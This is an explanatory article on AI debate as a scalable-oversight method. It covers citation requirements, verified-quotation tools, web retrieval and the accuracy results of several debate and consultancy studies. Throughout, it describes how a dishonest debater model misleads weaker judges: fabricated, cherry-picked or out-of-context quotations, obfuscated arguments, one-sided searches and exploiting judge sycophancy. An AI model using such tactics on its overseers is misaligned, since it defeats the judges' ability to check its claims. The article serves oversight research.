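# Citation Requirements and Web Retrieval in AI Debate

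## AI debate and the demand for sources

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than whoever has to check their work. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, picks one. Under a citation requirement, the debaters must support their factual claims with external sources, such as a book passage, a journal article or a web page, that the judge, the opponent or a program can look up. Researchers call this practice grounding.

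Debate is a method of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors. Many current models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate research at OpenAI in 2019, compares the situation where raters can't do this to hiring a physicist and paying for answers according to how good they look to a layperson. The physicist can then earn the full fee with lazy and incorrect work. Debate adds a second physicist, who earns the fee by exposing flaws in the first one's work.

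### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent trains to win.

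"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to consider every destination or every argument. The possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both agents are strong, and each attacks the weakest point in the other's case, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

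Debate has an analogy in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Let H be a fast procedure that stands in for the judge. With one agent, H can settle any question *q* of the form "there is an *x* such that H(*q*, *x*) accepts", where *x* is a proof or example that the agent finds. With an opponent, the form becomes "there is an *x* such that, for every reply *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts", so Alice wins only if her statement holds up against every reply Bob could make. Each further turn adds another layer, and with enough turns debate can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes that both agents play perfectly. It also assumes that H can work out the verdict from the question and the debaters' statements alone, which is possible in a dispute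 about a move in a board game but not in one about the contents of a document, unless the judge can also see the document.

Whether debate works with human judges depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Their reasoning is that a liar has to keep every new statement consistent with the earlier ones and with the facts, while the honest side needs to expose only one flaw. If the claim holds, they hope the game reaches an equilibrium in which both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because neither could gain by lying.

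Barnes and colleagues found reasons for doubt when people played the game. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long or confusing that the honest debater is sure it contains an error but cannot say where. This is known in later work, including *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can also break a question down in the wrong way and then make claims that are individually true but lead to the wrong answer. A rule that every claim must have a good source does not forbid this tactic.

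### Consultancy and the deceptive win rate

In the original debate game, the agents choose their own answers and may both defend the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, to test whether the right answer wins even when a debater is trying hard to defeat it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) distinguishes between these arrangements, as assigned-role and open-role debate. In its open version, one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway, and the opponent has to defend the other.

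To find out what the opponent contributes to a debate, researchers need a comparison without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, while the judge asks questions and then chooses between the same two answers as in a debate. They designed it as a worst case of RLHF, in which one expert of unknown honesty tries to satisfy a rater who cannot check the work. The even split gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate. It also makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because real assistants do not argue for the wrong answer half the time. Still, someone deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in a similar position to the judge in a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation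 as Interactive Proof* (2026) starts from this parallel.

The deceptive win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks the side assigned the wrong answer. When one side is right, the other is wrong and the judge must choose, every verdict is either correct or a win for the wrong side, so

deceptive win rate = 1 − judge accuracy.

A judge who decides by coin toss produces a rate of 50%. The equation fails if the judge may abstain or if both debaters defend the same answer. The rate also counts verdicts regardless of their cause, so it rises whether the honest debater argues badly or the dishonest one lies convincingly.

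Unlike in debate, the rate of successful deception in consultancy does not equal 100% minus the judge's accuracy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) calculates accuracy in consultancy as the average over two runs, one with the consultant assigned the right answer and one with the wrong answer. In a hypothetical case where a judge believes 90% of the consultants who are right and 60% of those who are wrong, accuracy is (90 + 40) / 2, or 65%, but deception succeeds 60% of the time, not 35%. The 35% error rate combines trusting a wrong consultant with doubting a right one, so a fair comparison with debate requires stating which error is meant.

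### A judge who cannot see the evidence

A judge can be weaker than the debaters because of a gap in reasoning, where the judge has all the facts but cannot work out what follows from them, or a gap in information, where the debaters have read something the judge has not. Irving and colleagues wanted to study the reasoning gap, but few systems in 2018 reasoned better than people. They therefore proposed to replace "thinks better" with "knows more" by giving the debaters a source that the judge could not see.

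Kenton and colleagues consider hiding the text from the judge an artificial handicap. They expect future systems to surpass their supervisors in mathematics, logic and other skills too, so they include tasks with no hidden text. The judge in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) can also see the whole problem and the proposed answer. The experiment in *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* combines a difference in model size with unequal access to the text. Its judge is a different size from the debaters, and only the debaters can freely read the descriptions of the fictional worlds they debate.

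Citations mainly address the gap in information between the debaters and the judge. A careful judge may find an algebra mistake by reading the transcript, but the transcript alone doesn't reveal that a debater has misreported what a document contains, as a short invented exchange shows.

Two debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing over whether a sleeping pill makes older patients more likely to fall. Both have read the report of a hospital trial, but the judge has not. Alice argues that the pill increases falls, and tells the judge that the report lists 31 falls among patients on the pill and 14 among patients on a placebo. Bob replies that she has swapped the columns and that the 31 falls were in the placebo group. The judge asks each of them why the pill would have the effect they claim. Alice answers that drowsy patients lose their balance, and Bob answers that patients who sleep through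 the night do not wander about in the dark.

One of them is lying about the report, and more questions will not help much, because each has a story that fits everything said so far. Let A be the possibility that Alice's account of the report is true, B the possibility that Bob's is, and T the transcript. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | T) / P(B | T) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(T | A) / P(T | B)].

The last ratio measures how much more likely this transcript is if Alice is truthful than if Bob is. If the liar can tell an equally good story whatever the facts are, the ratio is 1 and the debate doesn't change the judge's odds. A judge who already knows that sedatives cause falls will lean towards Alice, but no more than before the debate.

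Irving and colleagues (2018) note that two agents cannot usefully debate, for example, whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the result. Khan and colleagues warn of the same problem in debates without verifiable evidence. Irving and colleagues propose letting the agents reveal small pieces of the hidden material, provided those pieces cannot be lies.

In one proposed test, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may show the judge a single pixel. Alice, who is honest, claims that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob claims that it is a blade of grass next to a dog. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the disagreement narrows to the colour of one point, which she reveals. Usually neither debater needs to reveal anything. If Alice misstates a colour, Bob can use his pixel to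 prove it, so his silence counts as agreement. Evidence can therefore deter a debater from lying even if the judge never sees it, as long as the opponent could reveal it.

### Five questions about a citation

A citation is meant to support a claim about the world the way a pixel supports a claim about the photograph. The rules of the game guarantee that the pixel is genuine, but the debater writes the citation, so five questions need satisfactory answers before it can count as evidence.

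1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it contain the words quoted?
3. Does it support the claim?
4. Is it reliable?
5. Is it representative of the evidence?

A program can largely establish whether a cited source exists by requesting its web address or searching a catalogue for its title. A failed search strongly suggests that the source was invented but doesn't prove it, since pages disappear and catalogues are incomplete. Checking the wording of a quotation is even more mechanical, because a program with the source's text can search it for the quoted string. This method doesn't work for paraphrases, and an exact quotation can still mislead if the preceding sentence in the source retracts the point.

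Checking whether a passage supports a claim requires understanding both. Suppose a program finds Alice's sentence, which gives 31 falls on the pill and 14 on the placebo, word for word in the trial report. This shows that Bob lied about the columns. But the report also shows that 620 patients took the pill and 280 took the placebo, so the rate of falls was 5% in both groups. Alice's quotation is genuine, but it does not support her claim that the pill makes falls more likely. A language model can check for support, but its output may be wrong, whereas a text match gives the same result whoever runs it.

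Deciding whether a source is reliable also takes judgement. The nurses who counted the falls may have known which patients were on the pill, or the journal may have since retracted the report. Software can check a list of retractions or approved publishers, but it then relies on the judgement of whoever compiled the list.

Representativeness is harder still to check, because it depends on evidence outside the citation. If nine other trials reached the opposite conclusion, reading the cited trial will not reveal that. Someone has to know what the debater left out, and the opponent is the obvious candidate. Irving and colleagues noted that a debate explores one line of argument, while many questions require combining several. They suggest having one debater summarise all the evidence and letting the other challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the considerations combine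 in a way as simple as addition, but are unsure about more complex cases.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) formalize the worry in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their model, a debater can report accurately enough to win a debate that ends in the correct verdict, and still choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. They are concerned with what else the judge may absorb during the debate. A debater assigned the wrong answer can use the same freedom to change the verdict itself.

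Common citation faults fall under different items on the list. A fabricated citation names a source that does not exist or quotes words that its source does not contain, so it fails on existence or wording, the items that programs check best. A misattributed citation names a real source that does not back the claim, so it fails on support. A cherry-picked citation can pass on the first four items and fail only on representativeness.

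### Where the evidence lies

The difficulty of the five questions depends on what the debaters may cite. The simplest arrangement is to limit them to a fixed text. Michael and colleagues used short stories that the debaters could read in full, while the judge saw only the excerpts the debaters chose to reveal, each certified as verbatim. The source is known to exist before the debate starts, and a program that holds the story can check the wording. Reliability is hardly an issue, because the question is about the story, which is the final authority on itself. Support and representativeness remain open, but the opponent has the same few thousand words and can quote whatever the other side left out.

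In other experiments, the organisers supply the sources. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, gave their debaters and consultants reference material on disputed statements about COVID-19 and had them argue from it with citations. Whoever compiles such a set vouches that the sources exist and, to a large extent, that they are reliable. An opponent confined to the same documents can expose a debater who misrepresents them, but has no other documents with which to show that the set itself misrepresents the research as a whole.

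Irving and colleagues imagined debates in which the material is "the whole internet" and an agent reveals part of a page. Researchers now call a debate open-domain when the evidence may be anywhere. Anyone can publish a web page, and a page can change after a debater cites it and before anyone checks it. An honest debater could read all of a short story, but on the open web may never find the one article that would expose an opponent's selective use of evidence.

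Theoretical work on debate tends to simplify how retrieval works. Holland and colleagues use a model in which the judge can put a disputed step to an "oracle", an outside source of answers that may represent human judgement, sensor readings or search results, and can sample it repeatedly until the answer is clear. The samples are assumed to be independent of one another and of the debaters. Web search can break both assumptions, because ten pages may all copy the same press release, and a debater who picks the search terms partly determines which pages appear.

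## Verified quotations from a single text

Most early experiments on debate between language models limited the debaters to a single text that the judge could not read. Khan and colleagues built a quote tool for this setup, and later studies adopted it.

### The quote tool

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test whose question writers had read each document in full. They used only science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, or about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Because the events are fictional, a judge cannot work out the answers from general knowledge. Every reader with unlimited time had answered the questions correctly, but fewer than half of those given only 45 seconds with the story had done so. One debater defended the right answer, and the other defended the wrong answer that earlier readers had rated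 the best decoy.

Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round, the debaters made private notes, including a list of passages they might quote, and then wrote up to 150 words each at the same time. The quote tool works in four steps and resembles one that Ansh Radhakrishnan described in a 2023 update on debate research at Anthropic.

1. The debater copies a passage from the story into its argument and encloses it in a pair of quote tags.
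2. A program strips the punctuation and capital letters from both the quotation and the story, then searches the story for the resulting string of words.
3. If the program finds the string, it replaces the debater's tags with tags that mark the quotation as verified. If not, it marks the quotation as unverified. It ignores quotations that have no tags.
4. The judge reads the argument with the marks in place, under an instruction to trust only verified quotations. Quotations without tags count as unverified.

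The debaters know from their instructions that there is an external fact checker and that repeating a quotation brings no advantage. They are also instructed to point out when the opponent has offered no direct quotations. In later rounds, they see the marks on each other's quotations.

The check also affects which arguments reach the judge. In the main experiments, the debater model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the program marked the quotations in all of them. A second model, which like the judge could not see the story, then picked the version most likely to persuade the judge. It was therefore comparing any version with an invented quotation against versions whose quotations had passed the check.

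Ignoring punctuation allows a quotation with small copying errors to match, but it also means that a question in the story can pass as a statement. The match requires an unbroken run of words, so a quotation that skips a clause fails even if the debater marks the gap with an ellipsis. The program also doesn't consider the words around the quotation. If a story contains the sentence "Nobody in the crew believed that the captain had sold the ship", a debater can quote "the captain had sold the ship" and the program will verify it. The opponent can respond by quoting the whole sentence in the next round, which the program will also verify.

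Even so, a verified mark can help a judge decide between two debaters with equally plausible accounts. Suppose the judge starts at even odds on whether the captain sold the ship, and one debater quotes a line in which he counts the buyer's money. Assume that a story in which he sold the ship has a 50% chance of containing such a line, and a story in which he did not has a 5% chance. By Bayes' rule, a verified quotation multiplies the odds that he sold it by 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, to ten to one. If nobody checks quotations, a debater can make up such a line whatever the story contains, so the quotation does not change the odds, as in the dispute over the sleeping pill.

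The figures are made up, but the calculation shows that a verified quotation is strong evidence only if a misleading line is hard to find in the text. A longer text gives a debater more lines to choose from.

### Results on the reading test

Khan and colleagues had both people and language models judge the debates. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, served as debater and consultant. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

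| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The deceptive win rate in debate was therefore 12% with human judges and 24% with a model as judge. A model that could read the whole story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, so debate closed a little over 60% of the gap between an unaided model judge and one with the full text. The 60% accuracy of unaided human judges comes from a separate experiment on 24 other questions, because nobody could judge the same story twice, so the 28-point gain from debate is only approximate.

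The ten-point difference between 78% and 88% measures what an opponent adds when quotations are already verified. It does not measure the effect of the quote tool, because consultants had the tool too, and the same program checked their quotations. They also had 300 words per argument, to match the two debaters' combined allowance. The comparison with unaided judges does not isolate the tool's effect either, since it combines the effects of the arguments, the quotations, the check and the opponent.

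In consultancy, a consultant defending the wrong answer can mislead a judge with genuine quotations. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from such a consultant. These consultants quoted lines that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. The judges asked for contrary evidence, but when none appeared, they could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or the story contained none.

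The model judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive but rose as debaters did. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker ones more often used fake quotations, defined as those of more than seven words with no overlap with the story. They think reliable quotation is probably one reason GPT-4-Turbo beat the other models. It is hard to tell how much it contributed, because a model that copies text more accurately is likely to argue better too.

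### What the ablation isolates

To see what the quote tool contributes, Khan and colleagues ran an ablation with GPT-4-Turbo as debater, consultant and judge. The experts could only argue in one version, only quote in another, and do both in the third, as in the main experiments.

The judge was least accurate when it saw only arguments, more accurate when it saw arguments with quotations, and much more accurate still when it saw only quotations. This order held in debate and in consultancy. Khan and colleagues attribute it to the ease of lying without quotations and to the advantage that quotations alone give the side with the right answer. They still used arguments with quotations in the main experiments, because people find that format more natural to read and it is closer to how people use language models.

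Quotations alone worked well, which suggests that the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side more than the right one. A debater with a weak case can give a misleading explanation of a quoted line, and string matching does not test that explanation. The result may be specific to reading comprehension, where a few well-chosen lines can often settle the question, because a debate about a proof or a forecast would be hard to conduct using only quotations.

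Comparing arguments alone with arguments that include verified quotations doesn't isolate the value of verification. Without the quotations, the judge loses both concrete detail from the story and the program's assurance that the detail is genuine, and either loss could explain the drop in accuracy. Separating these effects would require a fourth version in which debaters may quote as they please but no program marks the results. If accuracy in that version fell to the level of bare arguments, the benefit would come from verification, whereas if it stayed near the level of the full system, the benefit would come from having quotations at all.

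A smaller test by Khan and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the check. They took finished debates on 150 questions and altered only the marks, either deleting the quote tags or relabeling verified quotations as unverified. They did this separately for the debater with the right answer and the one with the wrong answer. Under simple instructions, the model judge was about equally accurate whichever marks they altered, so verification was not affecting its decisions. The marks affected its decisions only after they rewrote its instructions to be strict about verified quotations.

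A verified mark therefore does not help a judge unless the judge is strictly instructed to look for it. Even with explicit instructions, model judges sometimes believed quotations that the program had marked as unverified. Khan and colleagues class this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what they are told.

The relabelling test is limited because its debaters expected a program to check their quotations, and most of what they quoted was genuine. Changing the marks afterwards shows how a judge reacts to a label, but not what debaters would write if they knew that nobody was checking. Verification is presumably valuable partly because it deters fabrication, and measuring that effect would require new debates without the tool.

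There is no ablation for human judges, but Khan and colleagues surveyed their 21 judges during the practice phase, and 16 replied. Of those 16, 13 (81%) said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding. These are self-reports, and people are often wrong about what persuades them. Still, the result fits with the higher accuracy of the human judges, who, unlike the models, may not have needed special prompting to discount quotations marked as unverified.

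### How the side with the right answer loses

If judges rely mostly on quotations, a debater arguing for the correct answer can lose by quoting badly. Khan and colleagues read every transcript in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer, along with the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, and labelled each wrong verdict with one or more causes.

In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the right answer had used the evidence poorly. This debater often failed to quote a line from the story that clearly supported the right answer or refuted one of the opponent's claims, or often repeated a quotation from an earlier round instead of finding a new one. In 26% of the wrong verdicts, this debater had not responded adequately to the opponent's arguments, and in 25% the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. Khan and colleagues did not attribute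 any of the wrong verdicts to this debater's use of unverified quotations.

Judges got 12% of all debates wrong, so poor quotation by the honest side played a part in about 8% of debates (0.12 × 0.67). The labels deserve some caution because the people who assigned them knew the right answer and had the story in front of them, which makes a decisive line easier to spot. They also examined only the debates that went wrong. Honest debaters may have missed good lines just as often in debates they won, and if so, the missed lines would explain fewer than 67% of the errors.

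Still, a more capable debater should find more of the right passages, so this source of error should shrink as models improve. Errors may persist where quotations can't easily establish the right answer. In 26% of the wrong verdicts, the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text.

No quotation can show that something never happens in a story. In a draft argument that Khan and colleagues print as an example, the question is how the narrator sees a man who poses as an alien to get a job. One debater argues that the narrator never expresses admiration for him. The opponent could disprove this by quoting a single admiring line. If the opponent doesn't produce one, the judge has some reason to believe that none exists. The strength of that reason depends on how well the opponent searches, and poor choice of quotations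 was the most common failing of these debaters.

More rounds did not help the model judges overcome such problems. Their accuracy was highest after one or two rounds, and weaker judges became noticeably less accurate with further rounds. Khan and colleagues suspect that a longer exchange helps the debater with the wrong answer when its opponent fails to find the best quotations for the right one.

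### The same test with human debaters

The earliest debate experiments on QuALITY used people in every role. Parrish and colleagues published two of them in 2022, as *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

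The null results may have occurred because the debates were too short. In a single turn, debaters cannot answer a misleading quotation. Michael and colleagues, who ran longer debates on the same test a year later, found that the judge had stopped after one round in a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. But Khan and colleagues' model judges did best with one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found that the number of turns made little difference. Length may matter more for human judges than for models, or the null results may have had another cause.

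Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to debate and judge, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotations. The interface highlighted genuine quotations in yellow and collected them in a side panel in the order they appear in the story, so the judge could see how they fitted together. Judges decided when to stop and lost a few points for every extra round.

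The judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, accuracy was 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, too close to count as a difference.

Weak use of evidence may explain part of this. Pairs of human debaters revealed an average of 362 characters of new quotation per round, out of a possible 500, while pairs of GPT-4 debaters revealed 127. About 35% of what GPT-4 quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans. Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that they may not have worked hard enough on GPT-4's instructions. Khan and colleagues, who warned their debaters against repetition and selected the best of 16 drafts, did find a clear advantage for debate between models.

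More quotation did not in itself lead to better verdicts. Human consultants quoted 402 characters per round, more than pairs of human debaters did, and over a whole session they revealed 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% in debates. But their judges were less accurate than debate judges, and consultants defending the wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time, even though all the highlighted quotations were verbatim. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants need more evidence because a judge has no other reason to trust them, whereas in a debate a claim gains credibility when the opponent cannot refute it.

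The human debaters also often missed evidence they needed, even with years of practice in competitive debate and access to the whole story. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. The 46% is lower than the 67% that Khan and colleagues report for GPT-4-Turbo, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because the teams used different categories and different debates.

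### When the judge can see the material

All the results so far come from judges who could not read the text. Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks with 128 questions each, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and four models of equal or lesser strength as judges. Three tasks hid an article from the judge, including QuALITY and a set of very difficult science questions with articles that explain the answers. In these, both the debaters and the judge had a tool that checked whether a passage occurred in the article. The other six tasks, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and college-level general knowledge, had no hidden text.

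Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task. Where an article was hidden from the judge, debate was more accurate than a judge answering alone without it, but less accurate than a judge who could read it. On the other tasks, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone.

Khan and colleagues had found a similar result in preliminary work. When GPT-4 served as both debater and judge, with no information hidden from the judge, it was less accurate than with ordinary prompting on nine of ten standard tests. A weaker judge, Claude 2, did not benefit from GPT-4's arguments either.

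We would expect this pattern if quotations accounted for much of debate's benefit, since debate helps most where quotations carry information that the judge lacks. But the pattern does not prove this, because a judge who cannot see the article is often close to guessing and has more room to improve from any kind of help. Kenton and colleagues also included a version of the difficult science questions without articles, which keeps the subject the same. But adding an article changes what the debaters know as well as what they can quote, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of quotation either.

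These experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and their models are now several generations old, so the accuracy figures apply to the debaters and judges of that time. The basic limits of string matching have not changed because they do not depend on the model.

More recently, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, used verified quotations in a task where the judge could read both the original request and the answer in full. Models looked for errors in other models' answers. Some answers were mathematics problems that had to meet a list of requirements, and others were verdicts on whether given evidence supported a claim or whether a question could be answered. Two debaters argued over whether an answer contained an error. They quoted from the request, and a program checked the quotations for an exact match.

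The protocol that Chen and colleagues propose is more cooperative than the debates above. The debaters still defend opposing verdicts, but their instructions ask them to accept valid points and supply what the other has missed. Chen and colleagues score the results by a measure called F2, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged answers that really contain an error, with recall *R*, the share of faulty answers that the judge flags:

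F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*).

The formula gives more weight to recall, because in this task missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm.

With Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini as debaters, the average score was 86.20 with the quote tool and 86.15 without it. Removing the tool lowered the score from 88.98 to 88.30 on the task of checking claims against evidence, where one might expect quotations to matter most, but raised it from 79.74 to 80.47 on the task about answerable questions. Chen and colleagues say the quote tool contributes to performance. But when they repeated the full protocol ten times with more random variation, the average score for this pair of models had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, far larger than the 0.05-point difference between having the tool and not having it.

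There is a simple reason to expect little effect. Let *D* be the document, *q* the quotation and *m* the mark that the program attaches to it. The mark depends only on whether *q* occurs in *D*, so a judge who has both can work it out:

H(*m* | *q*, *D*) = 0,

where H stands for the uncertainty that remains about *m*. In the experiments on QuALITY the judge had *q* but not *D*, and the mark resolved a real uncertainty. A mark could still save a judge the trouble of searching a long document, but the requests in this study averaged between about 120 and 520 tokens, which a model can easily reread.

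A second reason is that the debaters were instructed to cooperate rather than to win. Verification guards against debaters who would make up evidence to win, so this result gives little guidance about a debater that is trying to deceive.

In the same study, Chen and colleagues tested competitive debate, which they adapted from the scheme of Kenton and colleagues, with six pairs of models. Every pair scored lower than its stronger model did alone. In the worst case, GPT-4o mini paired with DeepSeek-R1 scored 24.89, while GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.20.

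Chen and colleagues explain this with a model from game theory known as cheap talk, in which messages cost nothing to send. Such a game always has an equilibrium in which the debaters' messages are unrelated to the truth, and a rational judge ignores them. The worst-case error rate with competitive debate, *V*, is then no better than the error rate *R* of a judge who sees only the debaters' initial answers and reasons, *X*₀:

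*V* = *R*(*X*₀).

The proof concerns the worst case, and Chen and colleagues accept that it is compatible with the good results on QuALITY. Verified quotations are one way to avoid the worst case. A debater cannot get a quotation marked as verified unless the text contains it, so when the judge cannot see the text, verified quotations provide information that talk alone could not.

Verifying quotations does not help with the kind of fabrication that Chen and colleagues observed in competitive debates, where dishonest debaters misinterpreted the requirements of the task. A debater can quote a requirement word for word, receive the verified mark, and then insist that a good answer violates it.

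## Debaters who search and cite the open web

A quote tool works because the debaters and the program all use the same text. On the open web, each debater finds its own texts. It chooses what to search for, and a search tool selects the few pages it reads, before it writes anything that a judge or an opponent could check.

### The retrieval loop

Debaters with web access usually work in a loop.

1. The debater turns the question, or the point in dispute, into a search query.
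2. A search tool ranks the available pages against the query. A web search engine ranks live pages. A tool for a fixed collection converts the query and every stored passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looks for the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's.
3. The software adds a few of the highest-ranked passages to the debater's prompt.
4. The debater writes its argument and attaches the titles or web addresses of the pages it relies on.
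5. The opponent replies, and the debater writes a new query aimed at the reply.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching passages for a model before it writes. Some debate systems search only once, before the debate begins, and leave out the last step.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-MAD*, describe the full loop formally. Let *c* be the claim under debate, *a′* the opponent's latest answer and *q*₀ the agent's previous query. In every round after the opening one, the agent produces a query *q*, a set of documents *D* and an answer *a*:

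*q* = Query(*c*, *a′*, *q*₀)

*D* = Retrieve(*q*)

*a* = Respond(*c*, *D*, *a′*)

Because the new query depends on the opponent's answer, a good objection can lead an agent to search for evidence it had missed. One test claim concerned how many runs the baseball player Mel Ott batted in. The early queries returned only single-season totals, and the system could not reach a verdict. A later query for his career total returned the figure, 1,860.

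The same loop works for a debater defending the wrong answer. In the dispute over the sleeping pill, Alice could search for "sedatives and falls in older patients" while Bob searched for "sleep loss and wandering at night". Each would find real pages that support their side, without having to misquote anything. If the judge sees the citations but not the queries, the transcript won't show that a search was one-sided.

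### What a single text provided

On the open web, an opponent's silence tells the judge less than it does in a debate about one short story, because the opponent may simply not have found the page that would refute a claim. Let *s* be the chance that the opponent finds a refuting page if one exists. By Bayes' rule, silence multiplies the odds that no such page exists by

1 / (1 − *s*).

An opponent's silence multiplies the odds that no such page exists by ten if the opponent would find an existing page 90% of the time, but by only 1.25 if the opponent would find it 20% of the time. In Tool-MAD, each search returns three documents and a debate lasts at most three rounds, so an agent reads no more than nine documents about a claim.

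Exact matching also becomes less dependable, both because pages change or disappear and because search tools often return an extract or a summary instead of the page. An honest debater that copies from a summary may quote words that do not appear on the page, and a string match would then flag the quotation as invented.

The web also has no agreed authority. Two web pages can contradict each other even if each was right when it was written. In one case from Jeong and colleagues, the claim concerned the police department of Fort Myers, Florida. The agent with live search found that the police chief had recently died, which counted against the claim. The benchmark's answer dated from before his death and marked the claim as supported, so an agent could lose a point for having more recent evidence.

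### COVID-19 claims with supplied sources

The COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues falls between debates over a single text and debates on the open web, because its debaters cited web pages but did not search for them. For each claim, the researchers collected the top 15 Google results, and GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that also served as debater and consultant, expanded the search snippets into longer passages. The researchers took care that the passages reflected the originals, but the debaters still relied partly on a model's account of each page.

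The pool contained both reliable sources and misinformation, so that both sides had something to cite. Reliable sources were plentiful, but to find misinformation the researchers often had to search untrustworthy sites directly or look further down the results. They therefore did some of the dishonest debater's searching, since on the live web it would have had to find those pages itself.

The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views on COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Each judge marked a claim as true or false and gave a confidence level. The judge then read three rounds of argument, could ask questions in each round, and judged the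 claim again. The table shows the share of correct judgements before and after 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Mainstream views | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical views | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |

The final ten-point advantage for debate is statistically significant overall, but most of it comes from judges with mainstream views. Among sceptics, the advantage is 4.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.2).

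The deceptive win rate in debate was 29.9%, down from the 36.8% of judgements that were wrong before the debate. The 40% error rate for consultancy understates how often deception succeeded. In 230 sessions, a consultant who could cite sources argued for the wrong answer. Judges favoured the wrong answer in 90 of those sessions (39%) at the start and 144 (63%) at the end. Consultants overturned about half of the 140 judgements that were initially right.

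Debate also made the judges' confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and a judge who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always reported 50% confidence.

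All 68 judges took part in the consultancies, which came first. The researchers then chose 51 of them to judge the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more attentive. Their accuracy before the debates was only 1.8 points higher, so they didn't know much more about the claims, but attentive judges may learn more from any exchange. The improvement from 63.2% to 70.1% avoids this problem because it compares the same judgements before and after a debate.

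### Why the gain cannot be credited to citation

These results don't isolate the effect of citations. Both debaters and consultants received the source pool and instructions to cite it, so the comparison between them measures the value of an opponent. The improvement during a debate combines the effects of the arguments, the citations, the opponent and the judge's own questions. To isolate the effect of citations, the researchers would have needed more debates on the same claims, with similar judges but no reference material. GPT-4o could have argued from memory in those debates, because its training data included a great deal about COVID-19.

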